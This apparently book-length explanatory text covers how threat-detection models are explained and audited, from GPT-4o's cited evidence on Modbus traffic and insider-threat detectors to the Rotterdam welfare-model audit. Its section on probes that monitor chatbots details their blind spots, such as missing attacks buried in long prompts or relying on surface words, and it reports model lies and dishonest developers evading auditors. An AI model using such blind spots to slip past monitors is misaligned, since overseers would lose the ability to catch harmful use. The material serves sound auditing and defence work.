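Researchers can test cited evidence by deleting parts of the input. In a sufficiency test, they keep only the cited evidence and check whether the decision stays the same. In a necessity test, they remove the cited evidence and check whether the decision changes. In the container example, the new registration passes both tests. It produces a score of 0.30 on its own, above the threshold of 0.25, and removing it lowers the score to 0.20. The change of ships fails both tests, although SHAP attributed 0.25 of the 0.60 to it.

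Evidence can pass one test and fail the other. If a message contains two alarming codes and either alone would trigger an alert, each code passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because removing it leaves the other to trigger the alert.

*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. GPT-4o classified messages in Modbus, a protocol that industrial equipment uses to send readings and commands, as "normal" or "critical". The researchers reduced each message to six short fields, including the command type, its length and the time since the previous message. They gave GPT-4o instructions and a few examples but did not train it further. It was right about 98% of the time on each of two public datasets.

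A second request then gave GPT-4o the message and its own decision, and asked it to copy out the fields that supported the decision. It also had to suggest one edit that would reverse it. The researchers ran the altered messages through the classifier:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only the cited fields | Decision stayed the same in 95.6% of cases |
| Remove the cited fields, all messages | Decision changed in 73.2% |
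| Remove the cited fields, "critical" messages | Decision changed in 95.3% |
| Remove the cited fields, "normal" messages | Decision changed in 44.2% |
| Make the suggested edit | Decision changed in 23.4% |

For critical messages, this is good evidence that the cited fields mattered. The figure may be lower for normal messages because they simply contain nothing alarming, and removing a few harmless fields doesn't change that. The last row shows a clearer failure, because GPT-4o's statement about what would change its own decision was wrong or unusable more than three-quarters of the time.

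Short messages make the tests easier to pass. If GPT-4o cites three of the six fields, the sufficiency test keeps half the message and the necessity test removes half. Kong and colleagues don't report how often removing the same number of fields at random would have changed the decision, so part of the effect may come from damaging the message. A message with missing fields is also an unusual input, like the impossible importers that SHAP can create.

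The tests check only the fields GPT-4o cited, not the one-sentence reason it wrote for each decision. Deleting fields cannot show whether a claim in that reason, such as one about danger to equipment, is true. The labels also do not guarantee that a "critical" message was harmful, because in one dataset the researchers labelled every message sent during an attack as critical, including any routine ones. They call their records audit signals and say that experts still need to evaluate them as explanations.

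Giving a language model SHAP values does not necessarily improve its explanation. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026), in *CyTReX*, built a system that writes ranked theories about suspicious traffic in small-scale power equipment, such as solar panels and batteries. Using an ordinary classifier's label and data from the equipment, a small language model ranked the right attack first in four of six cases. When they added SHAP values and rules from a surrogate model, it ranked the right attack first in two cases and "cold restart" first in five. When they also added a database of known attack methods, one answer matched the attack exactly, although some of the others described its likely effect, such as denial of service.

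Six cases are too few to show that SHAP values do harm. Two further tests are more worrying, because they used kinds of attack that were not in the classifier's training data. Both attacks were attempts to gather information about the equipment, but the full system ranked a replay attack first each time, so an analyst would have received a well-organised case for the wrong attack. Popoola and colleagues attribute this partly to the classifier's tendency to fit new behaviour into existing categories.

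All these methods work from a model's inputs and outputs, but other researchers study a network's internal features to explain its decisions.

### From the model to the person

A model's owner can make explanations misleading, so an explanation from the owner is weaker evidence than one an independent examiner has produced or checked.

Even a correct explanation describes only the model's behavior. An officer can use it to say that the container would have scored 0.20 if its importer had been an established company, but not that the importer set up the company in order to smuggle. That claim needs further evidence about the importer, and the explanation adds nothing to the facts the model was given.

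An explanation of a threat score shows why the model gave that score, but it is easy to misread as a list of grounds for suspicion. Drew and colleagues note that a rare company VPN, a service that routes an employee's traffic through another network, can raise an anomaly score although it is harmless. "Unusual VPN" would then correctly explain the score without being evidence that the employee had done anything wrong. Even a perfect explanation of SKYNET's score for the journalist Ahmad Zaidan could only have listed his travel and phone habits. To tell him from a courier, an analyst would have needed information the model never used, such as his reporting.

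## Looking inside neural-network detectors

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can also examine the numbers it computes between its input and its score. Researchers have tried this on detectors of insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their legitimate access, such as by copying confidential files before leaving the company.

### A working day as text

Some of these detectors are language models, neural networks that predict a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program writes each employee's day as a short text that lists logins, emails and copied files. The developers train the model on days from employees with no recorded misuse, then use it to predict the text of new days. The worse the prediction, the higher the anomaly score, which is the average of −log p over the day's tokens:

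s(x) = (1/T) Σ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. Suppose a short record has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Its score, using natural logarithms, is 0.38. If the last token is instead a surprisingly large number of copied files, with a probability of 0.01, the score is 1.41.

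*Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses the exponential of this average, called perplexity, to look for attacks in computer logs. The method assumes that attacks leave entries that differ from normal ones in words, syntax or order. Like other anomaly detectors, it can therefore miss an attack whose entries look normal.

*Facade* (2024) turns an action and its context into two vectors and uses the distance between them to score how unusual the action is. An engineer who opened a payroll file could then score high even if other staff open payroll files all day. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) splits each anomaly score into contributions from individual kinds of behaviour, so that analysts can see which ones raised it. It tests its networks on CERT, a set of simulated workplace logs with scripted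 insider incidents. Its best network scored the insider events, on average, at about the 96th percentile, which still left many harmless events above them.

### Scores that rank people instead of days

CERT is also the main test bed for *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026), a preprint that audits a detector built from the openly released language model Qwen3-8B. The detector's input text for each day starts with a profile of the worker's place in the organisation and simulated personality scores, followed by the day's activity.

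An analyst who reviews one person's alerts wants to know which of that person's days are suspicious. The usual AUROC doesn't measure this, because it compares each incident day with normal days from everyone. In the CERT data, 99.5% of those pairs involve two different people, so a detector could get a high AUROC by giving unusual people high scores every day, even if it could not pick out the day one of them stole something. Angdembay also calculated a separate AUROC for each of the 70 insiders, comparing that person's incident days only with their own normal days, and averaged the results.

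| Tokens counted in the score | AUROC across everyone | AUROC within each insider |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile only | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Behaviour only | 0.843 | 0.851 |

All three rows use the same predictions from the same model. Surprisal (−log p) on the profile tokens mostly reflects who the worker is, and it dilutes the signal from what the worker did. Leaving those tokens out of the average improved the ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

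The profile still affects the score, because the model reads it before it predicts the behaviour. When Angdembay replaced the profile attached to a day's activity with another worker's, the average surprisal of the behaviour tokens rose by 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The same swap made almost no difference in the original Qwen model, before training on CERT, so the detector had learned to predict different behaviour for different people. That can be reasonable, since a system administrator may have good reason to log in at night. But the same actions can then produce an alert for one employee and not for another.

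### Probes and sparse autoencoders

To find out what produces a score inside the model, a researcher needs to read the model's internal state. At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations (4,096 of them in Qwen3-8B).

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score, w·x + b. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, without changing the language model. If the probe predicts the labels well, the activations contain information about them.

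A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It rewrites the list of activations x as a combination of learned directions:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each direction d is an internal feature, and z is how active that feature is at the token. Training the autoencoder makes the combination match x as closely as possible while allowing only a few z values to be above zero. Angdembay's autoencoder had 8,192 directions and allowed at most four to be active at each token. It worked on the difference between the trained detector's activations and the original model's, so its internal features describe what the detector's training changed.

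Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to something a person can name, such as night-time logins, but someone still has to work out what that is. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that limiting the number of active directions loses some of the information in the activations, even when 64 are kept.

The two methods can also be combined. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes probes that use only the internal features whose average activity differs most between the two classes.

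### Which internal features to name

Angdembay chose the explanation for the detector's alerts in much the same way, taking the five internal features whose activity on incident days most exceeded their activity in a comparison group without insiders. Like a SHAP chart, the resulting list depends on the comparison. Insiders differ from other people in many ways besides their misconduct, so the list may reflect those differences rather than the misconduct.

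Angdembay checked this in an exploratory analysis of a second CERT dataset, which has only five insiders. Changing the comparison group, or weighting each insider equally, replaced much of the feature list. The original five internal features were active on only 14 of 73 incident days that were not used to select them, and those 14 days came from two people. Features chosen with equal weights were active on 39 days and for all five people, but one person still accounted for at least 78% of the difference used to select them. When Angdembay tested each insider with features chosen using data from the other four, the features were more active on incident days for three people and less active for two.

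Five insiders are too few to show how common this problem is, but the main dataset has a similar weakness. Among the insiders used to select its five internal features, one simulated employee accounted for 83% of one feature's activity. Saying that this feature "encodes insider behaviour" could mislead an analyst, because the feature might instead encode that employee's habits.

### Removing them from the model

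An internal feature can be more active on incident days without influencing the score. To test this, Angdembay set the five features to zero while the model processed each day's text, and measured how much worse it predicted the behaviour. The test used 35 insiders whose days had not been used to choose the features.

On incident days, the average surprisal rose by 4.41 millinats (thousandths of a nat), with a 95% interval of 1.81 to 7.28. The model therefore made some use of these internal features. The effect was small, equivalent to lowering each token's probability by about 0.4%. Swapping the profile had an effect roughly 35 times as large.

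If the features explained the alerts, removing them should have harmed the detector's predictions more on incident days than on ordinary ones. Angdembay compared incident days with similar normal days, adjusting for the effect of removing five other internal features that were often active. After this adjustment, the harm was 4.60 millinats smaller on incident days, with an interval of 0.62 to 9.43. The detector used the features to predict behaviour in general, and Angdembay found no sign that they mattered more when someone was stealing data.

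An earlier version of the analysis suggested that copying the features' values from a harmless worker's day into an insider's day "repaired" the model's predictions. After correcting the data, Angdembay found that values from harmless workers made the predictions worse than values from other insiders did.

### How similar is the control?

Almost any edit to a network's internal state can change its predictions, so the effect of removing features is hard to interpret without a control edit for comparison. Removing five other features is a rough control, because those features are mostly active at different places in the text. Angdembay therefore built a stricter control. At each token, this control keeps the chosen features at their original values, changes the other active features in the same way as the removal, and otherwise stays as close to the removal as possible. The effect attributed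 to the chosen features is the rise in surprisal from the removal minus the rise from the control.

"As close as possible" depends on how the auditor measures distance. Here is an invented example with two neurons and two possible controls:

| Edit | Change in neuron A | Change in neuron B | Rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | −4 | −1 | 10 |
| Control X | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Control Y | −2 | −1 | 9 |

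If both neurons count equally, X is closer to the removal, since it differs by 1 (in neuron B) and Y differs by 2 (in neuron A). But suppose neuron A typically varies by 10 and neuron B by only 0.2. Divided by those typical variations, the differences are 5 for X and 0.2 for Y, so Y is closer. The features' effect is 4 with control X and 1 with control Y, although the model and the removal are the same. Both ways of measuring closeness are standard, and neither is obviously wrong.

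Each such rule for measuring distance is called a metric, and it gives every neuron a weight. Angdembay's tipping radius estimates how far the weights would have to move, in the most damaging direction, before the effect disappeared:

r* = 2|θ| / ‖c‖₁.

Here θ is the effect, and c lists how fast θ changes as the logarithm of each neuron's weight changes. ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of those rates. If each log-weight may move up or down by r/2, the most damaging combination of moves changes θ by (r/2) × ‖c‖₁. Setting that equal to |θ| gives the formula.

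For the main detector, θ was about 4 millinats and the tipping radius r* was about 0.2. Changing the metric by that much alters the relative weight of any two neurons by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. The relative weight of some pairs of neurons differs between the two standard metrics by a factor of about 20,000, so the tipping radius is only 2% of the distance between the metrics on a logarithmic scale.

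The formula assumes that θ responds linearly, so Angdembay also rebuilt the controls with the altered weights and ran the models again. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard metrics. Changing the metric by that much removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size usually shifted the effect by no more than 11%, so an auditor who tried a few random metrics would have reported that the result was robust.

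This is a worst case. An auditor has to know the outcome already to find the damaging direction, and an honest auditor would be unlikely to find it by chance. In most of the runs, switching from one standard metric to the other changed the size of the effect by 1% to 46% and never changed its sign. But someone who wants a particular answer could search for a metric that gives it. Angdembay recommends that auditors fix the metric before they see results and publish the tipping radius with the effect, which would make such a search harder to hide.

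The headline figure is also weaker evidence about threat detectors than it seems, because 26 of the 34 runs used general-purpose language models not trained to detect anything. Among the eight runs on detectors, only the main one showed a statistically clear disappearance of the effect, and Angdembay labels that run exploratory. In most of the others, the effect was too small to measure well. Whether the changes that removed the effect were small also depends on the measure of distance. By another common measure, they ranged from 6.5% to 141% of the distance between the two standard metrics.

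The rest of the audit also has limits. The insiders in both CERT datasets are simulated. Some later runs used logs of real activity, but only to test the choice of metric. The sparse autoencoder learned its directions partly from data on people who later served as test cases. Angdembay is the only author and directed language models that wrote and ran analysis code. No analysts took part, so the audit could not test whether better-tested explanations would improve their decisions. Some alerts might get no explanation at all, because for one detector Angdembay could build valid controls for only 3 of 600 days.

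### Associated, depended on, supported

The most useful part of the audit may be its distinction between association, dependence and supported explanation, which applies to any claim about a network's internal features. A feature is *associated* with incidents if it is more active on incident days than on other days. The model *depends on* the feature if changing the feature changes the model's predictions. An explanation is *supported* only if that dependence is specific to the behaviour being explained and holds under the comparisons and assumptions the auditor declared. Even a supported explanation would not show that a worker meant any harm.

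By this standard, Angdembay's five internal features are associated with incidents, though a few individuals account for part of the association. The model depends on these features a little, but the evidence does not support the explanation that they detect insider behaviour.

Other research has also found association without dependence. Hallucinations are false statements that a language model presents as fact, and probes can detect them to some extent. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried to prevent them by changing the activations along the directions the probes had found. This failed in all seven models. The edits may have been too crude, but the probes' success at detecting hallucinations did not show how to prevent them.

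*Legible Failures* (2026) had better results with a narrower fault, in which a model mixes up which details in a text belong together. When the probe and the model's answer disagreed, the researchers moved the activations towards the probe's answer, and accuracy rose in all eight models they tested. They also ran several control edits. These results are evidence that the models' answers depend on the activations the probe reads, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

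### Probes that monitor conversations

Companies that run AI chatbots can use probes to flag harmful or high-stakes conversations. A probe can work for this purpose even if the chatbot does not rely on the direction that the probe reads, as long as that direction still separates harmful from harmless conversations when the topics and wording change.

Probes appeal to these companies mainly because they add little computation. The chatbot has already computed the activations, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a probe needs about a million times less computation than a second language model processing the same text. The paper's probes use activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six datasets of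 other kinds, including medical notes and mental health posts, where the average AUROC was above 0.91.

At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model tested. Half the test conversations were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were, as might happen in ordinary use, about 4% of the probe's alerts would be correct. GPT-4o labelled the training and test conversations, so the probe may have learned to reproduce GPT-4o's labels, including any mistakes, although people who checked samples of the labels mostly agreed with them.

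A probe may also respond to particular words instead of their meaning. To try to prevent this, McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier that only counted words, then discarded training examples that it could label from giveaways such as "trivial". The finished probe still flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it when they deleted "emergency".

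Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested for such false cues more directly. Their probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had been trained on, but a classifier using only word counts did almost as well. On two other collections of harmful prompts, the probes caught at most 43%, and sometimes almost none. The researchers then made harmful prompts harmless without changing their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. After the researchers reworded some of these harmless requests, the probes recognised at least 83% of them as harmless. The probes had apparently learned what a typical harmful prompt looks like.

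That is strong evidence against those probes, but better training data might produce better ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts that both use alarming words, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process (stopping a computer program). On held-out types of prompt from this set, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. On a separate set, the probes fell to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64. The probes therefore detected something beyond the wording, but on the separate set their advantage almost vanished for one of the four models.

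The probes in that second test flagged 0% to 3% of everyday requests, but 29% to 42% of harmless ones that sounded dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in the second. The same problem may also explain part of the collapse in accuracy that Wang, Wei and colleagues found. They used a fixed threshold, and accuracy at a fixed threshold can collapse even when a probe still ranks prompts fairly well.

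A probe can also miss a threat in a long conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. If a 50-token request for an attack sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the request hardly changes the average. A better design averages the scores over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to judge the same requests.

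| Error | Simple average probe | Short-stretch probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses attacks that develop over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

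The harmless security questions, such as how a famous breach happened, share vocabulary with real attacks, so they test whether a detector relies on false cues. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled them, and Kramár and colleagues included some in the training data. No method was best in every row of the results table. Combining two of them gave the lowest overall error, although the error bars are wide. In that combination, the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google now uses probes of this kind in live versions of Gemini.

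## What an auditor can test with different kinds of access

Google's researchers could test their probes on any prompt, because the company owns the model and holds the test data. Outside auditors, such as journalists, academics and regulators, can run only the tests that the owner's disclosures allow. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody has a complete view of a complex system. The system's developers know the most about how it works, but outside researchers and users often notice behaviour that never appeared in the developers' tests.

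### Five kinds of access

The customs office could give an auditor several kinds of access, each of which helps with a different question. It could publish a count of its alerts, score invented containers for the auditor, or hand over the model file. It could also release the code and data used to build the model, or the results of its inspections.

| Access | What an auditor can find out | What stays unknown |
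|---|---|---|
| Published outputs | How often the system flags each group | Why the groups differ, and how many flags are correct |
| Queries | How the score changes when a chosen input changes | How the model treats cases that nobody tried |
| Model file | Which features can affect the score at all | How people chose the data and the label |
| Code and training data | How people defined the threat, whom the data leave out, and which checks the developers wrote | How the finished model treats a particular case |
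| Real outcomes | How often the model is wrong, overall and for each group | The truth about cases that nobody investigated |

These kinds of access do not rank neatly from weak to strong. The researchers who found racial bias in the hospital software compared its scores with patients' health, without needing to inspect the model itself. An auditor with the model file but no data on outcomes could work out exactly how the model scores women without learning whether those scores are right.

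Some laws require only the first kind. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of software that helps employers choose staff. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the minimum content as mainly how often the software selects people of each sex and race and how those rates compare. The audit doesn't have to show whether the software picked the right people.

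Training data can't replace the model either, Cen and Alur note, because models built from the same data may differ in accuracy and fairness.

### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for deeper access. The paper defines "black-box" access as the ability to query a model, "white-box" access as full access to its inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access as access to code, data, documents and internal test results.

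They argue that a system has far too many possible inputs for an auditor to try. Rotterdam's welfare model had 315 features. Even if each were a yes-or-no question, the number of possible combinations of answers would have 95 digits. An auditor who tried 1,000 cases at random would have about a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one case in 10,000. With the model file, she could instead check whether any decision tree uses gender. If none does, the gender column cannot change anyone's score. Queries can show that a model uses a feature, but a finite number can't prove that it never does.

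Queries also test the whole system as one unit. If the customs office clears some importers by a fixed rule before the model runs, an auditor who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the rule or the model cleared an importer. And an owner who knows what the auditor will ask can adjust the answers to those questions without fixing the fault.

Some of Casper and colleagues' other arguments apply more to neural networks than to welfare models. An auditor with access to a gun detector's gradients, for instance, can search efficiently for small changes to a picture that would hide a gun from the detector.

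Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the model. They compare this to crash-testing a car, while access to the full model also lets an auditor inspect every part. Like a crash test, querying works on any model and doesn't require the developer to reveal its design. They accept that queries are sometimes insufficient, since they cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest.

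The results of query tests are guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice only if the auditor is querying the system actually in use and the owner passes on its answers honestly. Cen and Alur's claim that the match is guaranteed is therefore too strong.

Cen later tested this problem with Goyal and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They trained 1,500 small classifiers with five inputs each and simulated a dishonest developer. When an auditor asked about one case, the developer sometimes returned the model's response to a similar case that had received the opposite answer. A separate neural network played the auditor and tried to spot the swaps. When it saw only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Access to the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and access to all the internal layers raised it by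 roughly another 0.11.

The same researchers found that internal access helped little with a different task. They trained 1,650 classifiers and had the auditor estimate the gap between each model's average predictions for two groups. Internal access reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03, while asking about more cases reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's own network was large enough to use them. Because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, the auditor mostly needs more outputs.

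A standard formula shows how much the number of cases matters. If a model flags a share p of each of two groups and the auditor samples n people from each, chance alone will usually produce a difference of up to about

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 10% and 50 people per group, that is 12 percentage points. With 1,000 people per group, it is 2.6.

In a third test, Goyal and colleagues tried to detect lies told by language models. An auditor with one layer of activations and 100 conversations did slightly better than one with 3,000 conversations and no activations (AUROC 0.92 against 0.90). But on kinds of lie missing from the auditor's training data, AUROC averaged only 0.67, even with full access.

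The classifiers in the first two tests were tiny and used artificial data, and the dishonest developer did not try to invent false internal values. Still, the results suggest that queries can be enough to measure how a model treats different groups if the owner is honest, but that checking the owner's honesty requires more than queries.

### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, began the most complete outside audit of a government threat classifier by filing more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it asked, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code, according to *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Lighthouse published the results with the magazine *WIRED*.

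Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. Its 315 features included age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship, whether they played sports, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The model was a gradient-boosting ensemble of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. It added up the trees' outputs and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1.

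Officials referred the top tenth of the list for investigation. That would be about 3,000 people, but Lighthouse Reports found that the city usually investigated 1,000 to 1,500 a year. The city might skip someone it had investigated the year before. Some people only had to send in documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

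The city first sent the code, a list of the features and their importance, its own evaluations, and the handbook its data scientists used. With these, the journalists could do only a partial audit, which Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* describes as covering data quality, reliability, transparency and accuracy. In autumn 2022, facing possible court action, the city also agreed to hand over the model file.

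Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of bar charts showing how each feature's values were distributed. When the journalists opened the page's source code, they found the real records used to draw the charts. Figures elsewhere in their account imply that the data covered about 12,700 people. The records contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam later confirmed that it had disclosed them by mistake. After consulting lawyers and privacy experts, the journalists decided to use the records under restricted access and delete them after publication.

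Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, contrasts this luck with what usually happens in the United States. EPIC asked government agencies about Fraudcaster, a commercial fraud-detection program. Many never replied. Some sent contracts that promised validation tests, but when EPIC asked for the results, the agencies stalled or called them confidential. In Michigan, the state's unemployment system wrongly accused people of fraud. Ten years after the system launched, a lawyer for people it had wrongly accused told Feathers that he still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm.

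Rotterdam's code included a script for testing whether the model flagged too many people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status. No number of queries to the model could have revealed this script. The city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script, and said it had suspended the model after "similar internal assessments" found bias that the city could not remove. Both statements can be true if staff ran other tests later, but Lighthouse doesn't describe any such tests in detail.

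### Changing one trait and scoring everyone twice

The journalists wanted to know whether the model treated women differently from men. A gap between the scores of the real men and women in the data could have several causes, because the two groups may also differ in age, language and family circumstances.

In a paired test, the auditor makes two copies of the dataset. She records everyone as a man in the first copy and as a woman in the second, leaves every other feature unchanged, and scores both. Any difference between a person's two scores must come from the gender column.

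An invented example shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Suppose a model starts everyone at 0.30, adds 0.10 for women, and adds 0.20 for anyone who has not passed a language requirement. The city has 100 men, 60 of whom have not passed, and 100 women, 30 of whom have not passed.

| People scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| The 100 real men | 0.42 |
| The 100 real women | 0.46 |
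| All 200 people, recorded as men | 0.39 |
| All 200 people, recorded as women | 0.49 |

The average scores of the real men and women differ by 0.04, but the paired test shows that being recorded as a woman adds 0.10. The men's poorer language results raise their scores, which offsets more than half of that effect. If the city deleted the gender column, the paired test would find no difference, but the groups' average scores would still differ, at 0.42 for the real men and 0.36 for the real women.

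In symbols, let d = 1 if the model flags a person, let G be the person's group, and let C stand for all the other features. Comparing real groups tests whether

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0),

and the paired test checks whether

P(d = 1 | G = 1, C = c) = P(d = 1 | G = 0, C = c).

The paired test is narrower than Kusner and Loftus's counterfactual fairness because it changes one entry in a record without adjusting anything else the trait may have influenced.

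The auditor has to change some features together. For example, a person recorded as having no children can't have a "number of children" of two. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such dependencies by reading the code and the data. An auditor with only query access could easily have missed many of them and scored combinations of features that no real person could have.

### What the tests found

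For several traits, the two tests gave different answers about Rotterdam's model:

| Comparison | Real groups | Only the trait changed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women's average score 0.01 higher | Almost 0.02 higher |
| Parents in the high-risk group, relative to their share of the data | Almost 1.7 times | 1.09 times (with one child) |
| People who had not passed the Dutch requirement and people who had | Almost twice as likely to be high-risk | More than 1.5 times as likely |

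As in the invented example, the model penalised women directly, while other differences between men and women partly cancelled the penalty. Lighthouse still found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to land in the high-risk group. Parents were also overrepresented, but mostly because of features that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship, and only slightly because they had children.

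About 20 features concerned language. When the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be rated high-risk as the same people with good Dutch. One feature used numerical codes for 265 languages, and many recipients had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. The model put too many people with that code in the high-risk group. Age mattered most, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

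Small penalties can add up, so the journalists also changed several traits together. They built profiles from the single-trait results and from interviews with people who had been investigated. One profile was a mother of two with money problems. The model was almost three times as likely to flag her as it was to flag a man with the opposite characteristics. Another was an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who shared a home in a district where most residents have a migrant background. When the journalists gave everyone in the data his characteristics, the model rated more than 16% of them high-risk, compared with the 10% the threshold was set to produce.

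They then combined the two. When everyone was recorded as a migrant mother, more than 26% of the data was high-risk, over five times the share when everyone was recorded as a single Dutch man. Each feature on its own had a much smaller effect.

### What the audit could not show

The accidental disclosure did not include the labels, so the journalists didn't know which people had broken the rules. They could show that the model flagged women more often than men, but not whether it was wrong about women more often. If younger recipients did break the rules more often, an accurate model would give them higher scores. That wouldn't settle whether the scores were fair, since past investigators may also have scrutinized young people more closely.

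The journalists did have the city's evaluation of overall performance, which found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, knowingly or not. If "50% more accurate" refers to precision, about 32% of the people the model picked would have broken a rule.

The training data also represented the city's welfare population poorly. About half the people in the data had a fraud label, compared with that 21%. Only 52 were under 27, but a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Age was the most important feature, so the model's highest risk scores were based on very few examples. Investigators had chosen some cases at random, but others came from anonymous tips or from campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood.

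This affects the size of the results more than their direction. Lighthouse set its high-risk threshold at the top tenth of scores in the training data, which were higher than scores in the city as a whole. If everyone in the data were a migrant mother, 26% would be high-risk at that threshold, and nearly half would be at Lighthouse's estimate of the real one.

The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results. For gender, the group comparison reversed, with men slightly more likely to be flagged, but the paired test still showed a penalty for women. That makes the paired result more convincing. But the artificial records can't correct for the missing young people, because the journalists generated them from the same training data.

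They tested only the version of the model that Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021. The city retrained the model every year, and about 70% of its features were the same as in the 2017–2018 version.

The city accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of features four times before withdrawing the model in 2021. It now considered the language features an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. It defended the aim of finding changes in people's circumstances early, because a recipient who is overpaid for longer has more to repay. It said its next model would have "maximum transparency", but declined to share details.

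### When the city runs the auditor's tests

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the error rates that were missing in Rotterdam. The city had released documents and code for its welfare model as soon as the journalists asked, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore designed the tests, and the city ran them on the real outcomes and sent back totals.

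These totals were confusion matrices, separated by gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship, and full-time and part-time parenthood. They covered the original training and test data, a trial without consequences for applicants, and a live pilot, with results before and after the city tried to correct the model's bias. The journalists could use them to calculate how often the model had wrongly flagged people in each group, and found that new biases appeared in the pilot.

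Separate totals for two groups don't show how many people belong to both. If one table shows 100 wrongly flagged women and another shows 100 wrongly flagged non-citizens, the number of wrongly flagged non-citizen women could be anything from 0 to 100. To find a combined effect like the one for Rotterdam's migrant mothers, an auditor has to think of the combination in advance and request figures for it.

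The arrangement also depends on trust, because the city could have sent false figures. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, and the totals largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. But the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions were much the same. Poor record-keeping seems a more likely cause of the differences than deceit, but an auditor who receives only totals can't determine which it was.

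For simple comparisons between groups, truthfully reported totals may be more useful to an auditor than anonymised records. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending and another that predicts health insurance coverage. They found that removing or disguising details in individual records to protect privacy can greatly increase the errors in auditors' comparisons between groups. They also note that adding a little random noise to a confusion matrix hides any one person's record, usually without changing the totals much.

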